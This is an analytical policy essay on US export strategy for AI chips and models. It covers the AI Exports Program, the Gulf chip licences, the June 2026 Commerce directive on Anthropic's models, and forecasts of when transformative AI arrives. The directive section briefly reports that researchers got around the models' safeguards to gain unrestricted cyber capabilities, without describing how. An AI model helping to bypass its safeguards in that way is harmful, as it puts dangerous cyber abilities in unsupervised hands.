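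The exemption for American companies may do the most damage to goodwill. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier market in which Singaporean operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. Washington can more easily punish an American company that breaks the rules, which is a reasonable argument for treating it differently. But a Singaporean operator with no Chinese customers still needs a licence to buy chips, while an American competitor that rents 700 H200s to Alibaba may not need one. Washington could reduce the resentment by giving local operators the same exemption if they file the same monthly reports and let inspectors in.

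## Whether exporting the American AI stack wins lasting customers

Countries like Singapore and Malaysia put up with American conditions partly because nobody else can sell them enough advanced chips. The market-share strategy assumes that they will still choose American technology once they have other options. They are a fairer test of that assumption than China, whose government wants to replace Nvidia.

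### What the export programme offers

Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025 to carry out the AI Action Plan's call for exporting the American AI stack. One of its aims is that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", as quoted by CyberScoop. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme. Commerce launched the American AI Exports Program on the final day, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

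Companies apply in groups called consortia, each led by an American company. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each consortium must offer something in all five layers of the stack:

- chips, servers and related infrastructure, including cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- security for the models
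- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

Commerce presumes that a package's hardware meets the American-content requirement if at least 51 percent of its value is American. Suppose a package contains $60 million of chips and $40 million of other hardware. If all the other hardware is American, the chips need only $11 million of American content, or 18 percent of their price. If only half of the other hardware is American, the chips need $31 million, or 52 percent. Commerce counts American inputs, assembly and services connected with manufacturing, so the American share depends heavily on how it treats Nvidia's design work on a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. Commerce can also approve a package whose hardware falls below 51 percent.

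The rules on models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns a model. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American company installs, adapts and supports it, but Commerce will not accept one from a Chinese developer. That excludes Kimi K3 and the other leading open-weight models. Because a sale need not include all five layers, a buyer can easily get around this by buying the American servers and downloading K3 itself.

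Commerce also makes an exception for what it calls "National Champion Enterprises", foreign companies that may provide the main hardware or the models, but only in packages for their own country. Under this exception, a French company's model could be part of a package for France but not one for Morocco. The exception gives governments that want a domestic AI industry a reason to take part, though it also means less of the stack is American.

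Commerce puts the packages it selects on a "menu" that American officials promote to foreign buyers. The consortia offering these packages can get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export licensing and referrals to federal lenders. Commerce does not guarantee them a licence, a loan or a sale.

Commerce had received 78 applications by the time they closed on 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had planned to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, so applications that were complete on arrival should have had decisions by late September. It announced the first 33 consortia on 16 November. They have 19 lead companies between them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

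It is too early to judge the programme by sales, because the selected consortia have had less than three weeks to find buyers through it. But critics had already questioned whether it would produce many extra sales. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft instead of a way to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

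Salesforce's consortium shows why this is a reasonable worry. The company sells business software, and its package combines its own cloud system, data tools and AI agents with models from Salesforce and others. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Salesforce's technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If a government that already uses Salesforce buys the package, American technology gains little that it would not have had without the programme.

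Commerce requires applicants to describe their foreign competitors, and it considers a proposal stronger if US government help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But applicants don't have to name a buyer, so officials must judge the effect of their help before they know who it would influence.

On 30 November Commerce opened a second route, for consortia formed around a particular deal. These consortia need to offer only the layers the buyer wants. This is probably closer to how governments buy technology, since many already have a cloud provider or want local applications. It also weakens the idea of the stack as a package, in which selling the chips helps sell the models.

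### Chips promised, licensed and delivered in the Gulf

The biggest sales of American AI hardware to foreign governments and their companies have come from direct negotiation, mostly in the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt project that the Emirati company G42 is building with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

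The partners promised to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world’s largest set of AI data centres* (2025), estimated that a server with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips uses about 140 kilowatts. On that basis the first stage would hold:

(200,000 ÷ 140) × 72 ≈ 103,000 chips

The whole campus would hold about 2.5 million, or somewhat fewer once cooling takes its share of the electricity.

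The licences were much smaller. In November 2025 Commerce let G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's chips would use about 68 megawatts, a third of the capacity of Stargate's first stage. G42's American partners could apply for their own licences.

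Earlier that same day, Humain had said that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that eleven months later Humain announced a plan with Nvidia for about 27,000. That is less than 5 percent of the original figure, though Humain may order more later. Installation was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

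TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD's MI355X chips, linked by Cisco's networking equipment, are already running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers.

Qatar reached the most recent agreement, on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American companies' data centres there. The AI diffusion rule's basic cap would have allowed Qatar about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s through 2027.

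| Country | Announced plans | Washington's authorisation | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Five-gigawatt campus, about 2.5 million chips at TrendForce's rate | 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no licence needed by approved companies since July 2026 | First 200 megawatts promised for 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips for Humain | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for Humain | AMD systems running; about 27,000 Nvidia chips planned from late 2026 |
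| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce has agreed to authorise the full amount | Agreement reached in November 2026 |

Commerce made the 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gave little detail. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. The announcement of the Qatar deal is a little more specific, requiring Qatar's data centres to control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will monitor compliance. Without the full terms, outsiders cannot tell whether these checks would catch a Chinese company renting chips through an intermediary.

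In July 2026 the US government stopped requiring licences for AI chips for the UAE government, G42, its cloud company Core42 and American companies operating in the UAE, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. BIS can therefore no longer enforce its conditions on these buyers by refusing the next licence. It would have to withdraw a company's approved status, a more drastic step against an ally.

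Commerce's stated reasons were decades of cooperation against Iran, Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, Freifeld reports. These reasons had little to do with AI. If the Emirates buy American chips because they depend on Washington for security, their purchases don't show that the technology itself keeps customers loyal. A government that falls out with Washington over Iran might also start looking for other chips.

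The Gulf's dependence on a single company, Nvidia, is another risk. After Huang resigned as its head in November, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the Gulf deals would survive because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but to check more carefully how customers use the chips. Huang returned within two weeks, so neither prediction was tested much.

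### Chinese chips and models abroad

The Gulf deals say little about whether American chips can beat Huawei's in open competition, because Huawei could not have filled the orders. By total processing performance, a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s. If Qatar's 300,000 chips are about as fast, they come to:

300,000 × 2.3 = 690,000 H100-equivalents

That is more than three quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Huawei's customers in China want those chips too.

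One of Huawei's few publicised attempts to sell AI chips abroad was in Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026. The ministry withdrew the remarks within a day. Even if all the chips had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 1,800 H100s, compared with about 80,000 for G42's first licence. BIS had warned companies worldwide that same month about using Ascend chips, so Malaysia's quick retreat suggests that American pressure also deters buyers.

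Supporters of exports expect customers who choose Nvidia now to stay after the shortage ends. That is plausible, but nobody can check it until Huawei has chips to spare, which could take until 2030 even on Epoch's optimistic forecast.

Chinese models are already competing, since developers can run the open-weight ones on American chips. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models rose from about 1 percent of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and often care about price, so its figures probably overstate Chinese models' share among large companies and governments.

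Some public institutions have also chosen Chinese models. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google. Singapore is a close American partner and buys many Nvidia chips, but those purchases did not commit it to American models.

The export programme does little to help American companies win over programmers. It offers introductions, faster licences and finance, which matter most for expensive projects that need government approval. A programmer choosing between Qwen and an American model needs none of these. A good American open-weight model would compete with Qwen more directly.

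### The June 2026 directive

While Commerce was still taking applications to export American models, it stopped foreigners from using two of the best ones, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just released. On 12 June, Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access either model.

BIS often uses "is-informed" letters like this one to tell a chip company privately that it needs a licence to supply a particular Chinese customer. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, this letter covered everyone, anywhere, who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. It therefore applied equally to a British hospital, a Chinese intelligence agency and some of Anthropic's own employees in the United States.

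Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The government was worried about hacking. According to public reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, which gave them unrestricted use of the models' cyber abilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning came from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon.

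Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, would not confirm this when a House committee asked him in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. BIS had not consulted the State, Defense and Energy departments, which it would consult on a licence application, and Kessler said it didn't have to.

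Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It called the flaws minor and said that other companies' models had them too, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a process set by law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", a standard it believed the directive did not meet.

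The government had a serious reason to act if the safeguards had failed, because the models' cyber abilities were well known. But a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy, since an American criminal could use the same method and the letter as written would have left American users with full access. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied on a power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

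Commerce also had to treat using a model as an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Calling this an export contradicted BIS's earlier rulings on remote access, and Congress had not yet passed the Remote Access Security Act.

The best argument for Commerce is that competitors could use their access for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

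Commerce began easing the restriction on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, "certain trusted partners" and those partners' foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5 and did not help customers abroad. S&P Global reports that Commerce partly reversed the restriction after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

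Commerce still claims this power. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the government's voluntary testing scheme. Trump had created that scheme ten days before the directive, and it lets developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. In November BIS formally abolished the diffusion rule's control on model weights. Foreign customers can therefore find no published rule restricting these models, but they know that Commerce can still restrict them by private letter.

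### Leverage and trust

The more a foreign customer would suffer from losing American technology, the more it might concede to avoid a cut-off. But as with chip sales to China, one cut-off gives customers a reason to prepare for the next, and their preparations reduce Washington's leverage.

Suppose a foreign bank gains $10 million a year by using an American model instead of the best alternative, and a sudden cut-off would cost it $50 million. It should keep the American model as long as it thinks the yearly chance of a cut-off is below:

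10 ÷ 50 = 20 percent

Now suppose that the bank can keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. This costs $2 million a year and reduces the damage from a cut-off by $45 million, to $5 million. The backup is worth buying if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above:

2 ÷ 45 ≈ 4.4 percent

If the June directive raised the bank's estimate from 1 percent to 10 percent, the bank would keep using the American model and buy the backup. American market share would not change, but being cut off would cost the bank only a tenth as much. The backup would also make it safer for the bank to stay with the American supplier. So the directive could greatly weaken American leverage without affecting sales.

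The danger of being cut off is more immediate for models than for chips. A customer loses a model at once if the American company hosting it switches it off, but can keep using chips it owns for years. A government worried about American reliability might therefore buy Nvidia chips and run a Chinese open-weight model on them, since nobody can remotely withdraw a model it has already downloaded.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar as part of a broader plan for small and medium-sized countries, which also includes running models on computers they control, keeping open-weight models as a hedge, sharing resources with neighbours and negotiating guarantees of access. They don't think most countries can train leading models themselves, because the cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If a country took three years to prepare, the cost would be between 8 and 43 times as high as when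 it started.

They also warn that relying on open-weight models as a hedge carries more political risk than people assume. A downloaded model doesn't improve, so a country that relies on Chinese models needs Chinese companies to keep releasing new ones. Beijing could stop those releases, much as Washington stopped access to Mythos, though in this case the country could keep using the models it had already downloaded.

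The directive did not stop Gulf governments from buying American hardware. Humain announced its new Nvidia order four months later, and Qatar signed its agreement the month after that. Neither had a good alternative supplier of chips, and the directive concerned models, so their purchases don't show that they trust Washington as much as before. Gulf buyers may also be unusual in relying on the United States for their defence. European and Asian governments would be a better guide to the damage, because they buy more software from American companies and have more engineers of their own. But backup systems take time to build, and their owners have little reason to publicise them.

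Washington could reduce the need for backups by publishing in advance what would make a model too dangerous to export, and by exempting allies unless there was evidence against a particular user. Anthropic asked for a similar process. These changes would make a sudden cut-off harder, so Washington would have less leverage in a crisis, but customers would be more willing to depend on the United States.

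### How to measure lasting market share

Sacks's target of 80 percent of the world market could mean very different things depending on what he counts. Announced deals are the worst measure, as Humain's 600,000 chips show. Computing power in use is a better measure, but it mostly reflects who could supply chips during a shortage.

Renewals would say more about whether customers last. Suppose American companies start with 80 percent of the market, customers replace their chips every four years, and those who leave don't come back. After three rounds of replacement, the American share would be:

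| Customers who stay each time | American share after 12 years |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 58 percent |
| 75 percent | 34 percent |
| 60 percent | 17 percent |

These renewals are evidence of loyalty only if the customer also had a real Chinese offer. A government may buy Nvidia's chips twice simply because Huawei had none to sell. The Commerce Department could fairly easily ask each consortium which competitors made an offer, who won and whether American support changed the outcome. It could then compare the results with similar deals outside the programme.

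Market share should be measured separately for chips and models. A data centre in Jakarta could use only American chips but split its work evenly between American models and Qwen, a Chinese one. Revenue is a poor measure of model use because many Chinese models are free. Downloads exaggerate their use, since people download models they never run. The number of tokens each model produces is a better guide, though companies that run open-weight models on their own computers rarely publish it.

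Customers' access to backup suppliers is the hardest thing to measure. Officials could ask large customers how long switching would take and whether they have tried it. A bank that could move to a Chinese model over a weekend still counts in the sales figures as a customer of American firms, but Washington would have very little leverage over it.

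## What each strategy assumes about when transformative AI arrives

A market-share strategy pays off slowly, because it takes years to find out whether customers are loyal and Huawei may have few chips to export before 2030. Denying chips to a Chinese developer can hold it back within a year or two. People who expect transformative AI within a few years therefore tend to favour denial, because slower policies would come too late. Those who expect it in a decade or more tend to favour sales, because customers and software habits would have time to matter.

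This pairing leaves out how easily China could copy a breakthrough, and what it could do with the chips in the meantime.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, tried to separate these questions in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which *Foreign Affairs* published in January. They think most AI policy arguments depend on hidden assumptions about the future, and they ask three questions to expose them:

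- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or plateau for a long time?
- Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to build the best AI, or does it plan to imitate others later?

Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses humans and can keep improving itself. The alternative is AI that is very good at some things, such as mathematics, but poor at others, and that stops improving at least for a while. Catching up is easy if a rival can steal a model, distil it or train a similar one on older hardware, but hard if the rival also needs the original developer's chips, data and expertise.

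With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds:

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China racing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten controls on the whole chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability" |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect model weights, computing power and talent; share selectively with allies |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Chip controls are nearly useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they buy time |
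| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Spread American systems abroad before China does; perhaps use a brief lead to block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, but don't let them hinder sales abroad |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Give partners access, but keep critical elements at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Controls help less, and might even hurt American efforts to spread its technology |
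| 8 | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the default around the world |

Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls directly only in the four worlds where China is racing. They want controls in the two where catching up is hard, and expect much less from controls in the two where it is easy. Whether superintelligence is possible mainly affects how strict they think the controls should be.

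They may underrate chip controls if China catches up by theft. Suppose China stole the weights of a superhuman AI researcher on the day an American company finished it. If the United States had seven times as much computing power, it could still run about seven times as many copies. Chips would then be the main remaining difference between the two countries.

American policy also affects which world comes about, as Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge. Selling chips to China helps it catch up. Refusing to sell them gives Beijing another reason to develop its own, and if it succeeds, American chip controls stop working. Officials therefore can't simply work out which world they are in and then pick the matching policy.

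None of the three questions is about timing, either. A plateau might last until 2040 and be followed by superintelligence. The advice for World 5 might then apply for 14 years, and the advice for World 1 after that. What the United States sold during the plateau would affect how well prepared it was for superintelligence.

### The argument for sales if superintelligence is not near

On 26 February 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*, a reply to critics of the H200 sales. The reply accepts that a strict blockade might make sense if superintelligence were a few years away and needed chips that only the United States had, because a short delay for China could then give American companies a permanent lead.

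But according to the commentary, AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall". Larger models were bringing only modest improvements, and future progress would come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The leading models had become commodities that differed mainly in price and ease of use. Strict controls would therefore not protect a decisive lead, and American companies would lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese chipmakers.

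Brookings's conclusion wouldn't follow even if AI progress had stalled. Brookings relies on Sullivan and Feldman's framework but considers only its question about superintelligence. In the framework's World 5, AI has plateaued, but Sullivan and Feldman still want export controls because catching up is hard and China is racing.

A plateau could also make the number of chips more important. If everyone had equally good models, countries would compete over how widely they could use them. Wide use takes computing power, and agents like Claude Code need a lot of it.

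The original controls did not depend on superintelligence being near. Brookings quotes Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying that they really came from the National Security Council's belief that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". That belief could be correct whether superintelligence takes three years or thirty. The reasons BIS published were about weapons and surveillance.

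The commercial part of the argument is better, since a sales ban does give up revenue and leave Chinese customers to Huawei. But Beijing later blocked most of the H200s that Washington licensed, so the market Brookings wanted American companies to keep was never fully open to them. The commentary also cites Z.ai's GLM-5 as a model built entirely on Chinese chips, but public evidence doesn't establish that.

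### Had AI progress stalled?

The claim that progress had stalled was doubtful even in February. The day before Brookings published its commentary, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the excitement and unease over a graph from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts.

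Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of 2026. The best measured model at the time had reached about five hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the best model's time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

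METR published results on a harder set of tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that multiplies them by:

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is well short of Cotra's revised guess, although the two figures are hard to compare because the tasks changed. If the trend continued from 27 hours, models would take another 22 months, until autumn 2028, to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time human work.

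The speed of improvement is more certain than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

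Models are also improving less evenly than the trend suggests. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments, too. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction. These weaknesses are the strongest evidence for a plateau, because AI that cannot judge which ideas are worth pursuing may not be able to take over AI research.

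More evidence came from OpenAI on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for how well its models predict text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives each possible next piece a probability, and developers score it on the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Over N pieces of text with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the loss is:

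loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants companies to compare this measure and use it in shared safety standards.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures, which cover 13 models and use code from the company's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the right answer had been growing by about 2 percent a year and was now growing by 17 percent:

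e^0.022 ≈ 1.02 and e^0.156 ≈ 1.17

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) calls this rare evidence against a plateau from a closed laboratory. But the evidence covers less than a year of faster progress at one company, and predicting OpenAI's code is only one kind of task.

The figures also help explain Brookings's mistake. Pretraining improved slowly through 2025, which gave some reason to think that scaling had run into trouble. But models were getting better in other ways. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. The slow phase of pretraining ended in the same month that Brookings published its commentary.

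### Forecasts of when it will arrive

Much of the argument about when transformative AI will arrive now concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Rhodium Group considers it central to the debate over export controls.

METR looked for signs of this at Anthropic, which gave it unusual access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The assessment is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

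METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

This surprised even forecasters with short timelines. The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August. Under the group's most aggressive model at the time, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November was less than 4 percent.

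After the METR report, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and all their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

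| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues | AI that replaces a leading company's software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 percent chance before 2029 |
| November 2026, Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| November 2026, Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |
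| 2026, many AI company leaders, according to Segal | Superintelligence | In three to five years |

These milestones differ from transformative AI, which has to change the economy and the balance of power. A company could automate its own research in 2027 and still need years to produce those effects. The forecasts also change quickly. Over three months, Kokotajlo's expected date for a superhuman researcher moved by about a year, mostly because of one heavily redacted report.

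Still, recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

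Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that things they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. Applying the same correction to their forecasts of superintelligence would widen the range from three to five years to three to 15 years, or roughly 2029 to 2041. The correction may not work for such distant events, but if it does, the forecasts of even the best recent forecasters are consistent with both short and long timelines.

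### Whether chip policy comes too late or wears off

Some critics think chip policy fails on either timeline. If AI takes off before 2028, the chips and factories that matter are already in place or under construction. If AI instead adds a few percentage points to annual economic growth, it will spread around the world long before any country gains a decisive advantage. The countries that use AI best would then benefit most, wherever the chips came from.

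These critics also compare a chip ban to a tax, because it raises the price for Chinese buyers but smugglers and cloud companies will supply them as long as the profits are high enough. China could also use weaker chips if its electricity were cheap enough to make up for their inefficiency.

The electricity argument is weak, because electricity is a small part of the cost. An H200 that costs $30,000 and lasts four years costs $7,500 a year. If it uses one kilowatt including cooling, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs:

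1 × 8,760 × $0.08 ≈ $700 a year

Even free electricity would save less than a tenth of the total cost. China's problem is a shortage of good chips, which cheap power doesn't solve.

Supporters of controls accept that some chips will get through, but argue that imperfect controls can still have a large effect. For example, Russia found buyers for its oil despite sanctions, but had to sell it for about $15 to $20 a barrel below the world price in 2024 and 2025.

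Their main reply is that transformative AI may arrive between the two extremes. If it arrives between 2028 and 2035, refusing to sell China chips now would already be affecting Chinese AI, and controls on chipmaking equipment would start to affect it around 2030. China would probably still be well behind in chipmaking. New factories could also matter within that period, since TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about five years from announcement to production. At least one of the critics came to accept that export controls could make a difference in these years, but remained unsure that they were worth the conflict with China.

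That debate took place in 2025, and the latest forecasts suggest that new controls are now more likely to come too late. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, refusing a shipment now will barely affect who develops them first. It could still affect how many China can run in 2028, which may matter more if Lifland and colleagues are right that China could probably steal the method for training them.

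### Denial on a long timeline

If transformative AI is a long way off, chips sold now will have worn out before it arrives, so the argument for denying exports applies mostly to chipmaking equipment.

China has found lithography especially hard. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, its best-known maker of lithography machines, still had almost no share of the market in 2025, after more than two decades. If China cannot make enough good chips until the late 2030s, equipment controls could preserve an American lead for most of the time before transformative AI arrives, even if it arrives late.

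A lead in computing power can also grow. Better AI can help engineers design chips, write more efficient software and find new materials, all of which provide more computing power for the next generation of AI. If this made American chips improve just 5 percent a year faster than Chinese ones, the gap after 15 years would be about twice as large:

1.05^15 ≈ 2.1

Equipment controls would help the market-share strategy, too, by postponing the day when Huawei has chips to spare for export.

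The main objection to equipment controls is that China has a long time to respond. An industry forecast put China's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2025 at $38 billion, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. Its government can keep funding chipmakers for longer than most private investors would. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and proposes combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. This is a good reason not to rely on equipment controls alone, but it isn't much of a reason to sell China the machines, since that would shorten the delay.

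### Sales on a short timeline

On a short timeline, the case for sales rests on the premise that the greatest danger may be neither country being able to control the AI systems it builds, and has little to do with winning customers. Lifland and colleagues, who have some of the shortest timelines, think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would need China's consent.

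Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that slows both countries. Such a threat works only if there is trade to restrict. Someone who accepts this reasoning could favour selling China some chips now, so that Washington can threaten to stop, or offering to sell more once Beijing agrees to limits.

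Sales might also make an agreement easier to check, because inspectors would find American chips in known data centres easier to monitor than smuggled chips or secret stocks of Huawei chips. Ben Thompson also fears that China might move against Taiwan if it expected to fall behind, a concern that is more pressing if transformative AI arrives soon.

But chips are awkward to bargain with, because a cut-off stops only future deliveries, and if transformative AI arrives soon, China may already have all the chips it needs. Beijing also kept hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s waiting in Hong Kong, so it may not give up much to get more. It might care more about ending the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, but that would be a much larger concession for the United States.

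The bargaining argument is therefore a better case for offering future chip sales in return for an agreement than for selling chips now and hoping an agreement follows. Washington would have to keep refusing to sell until Beijing accepted the offer, which in practice is a denial strategy with a stated condition for ending it.

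## Comparing the strategies when the arrival date is unknown

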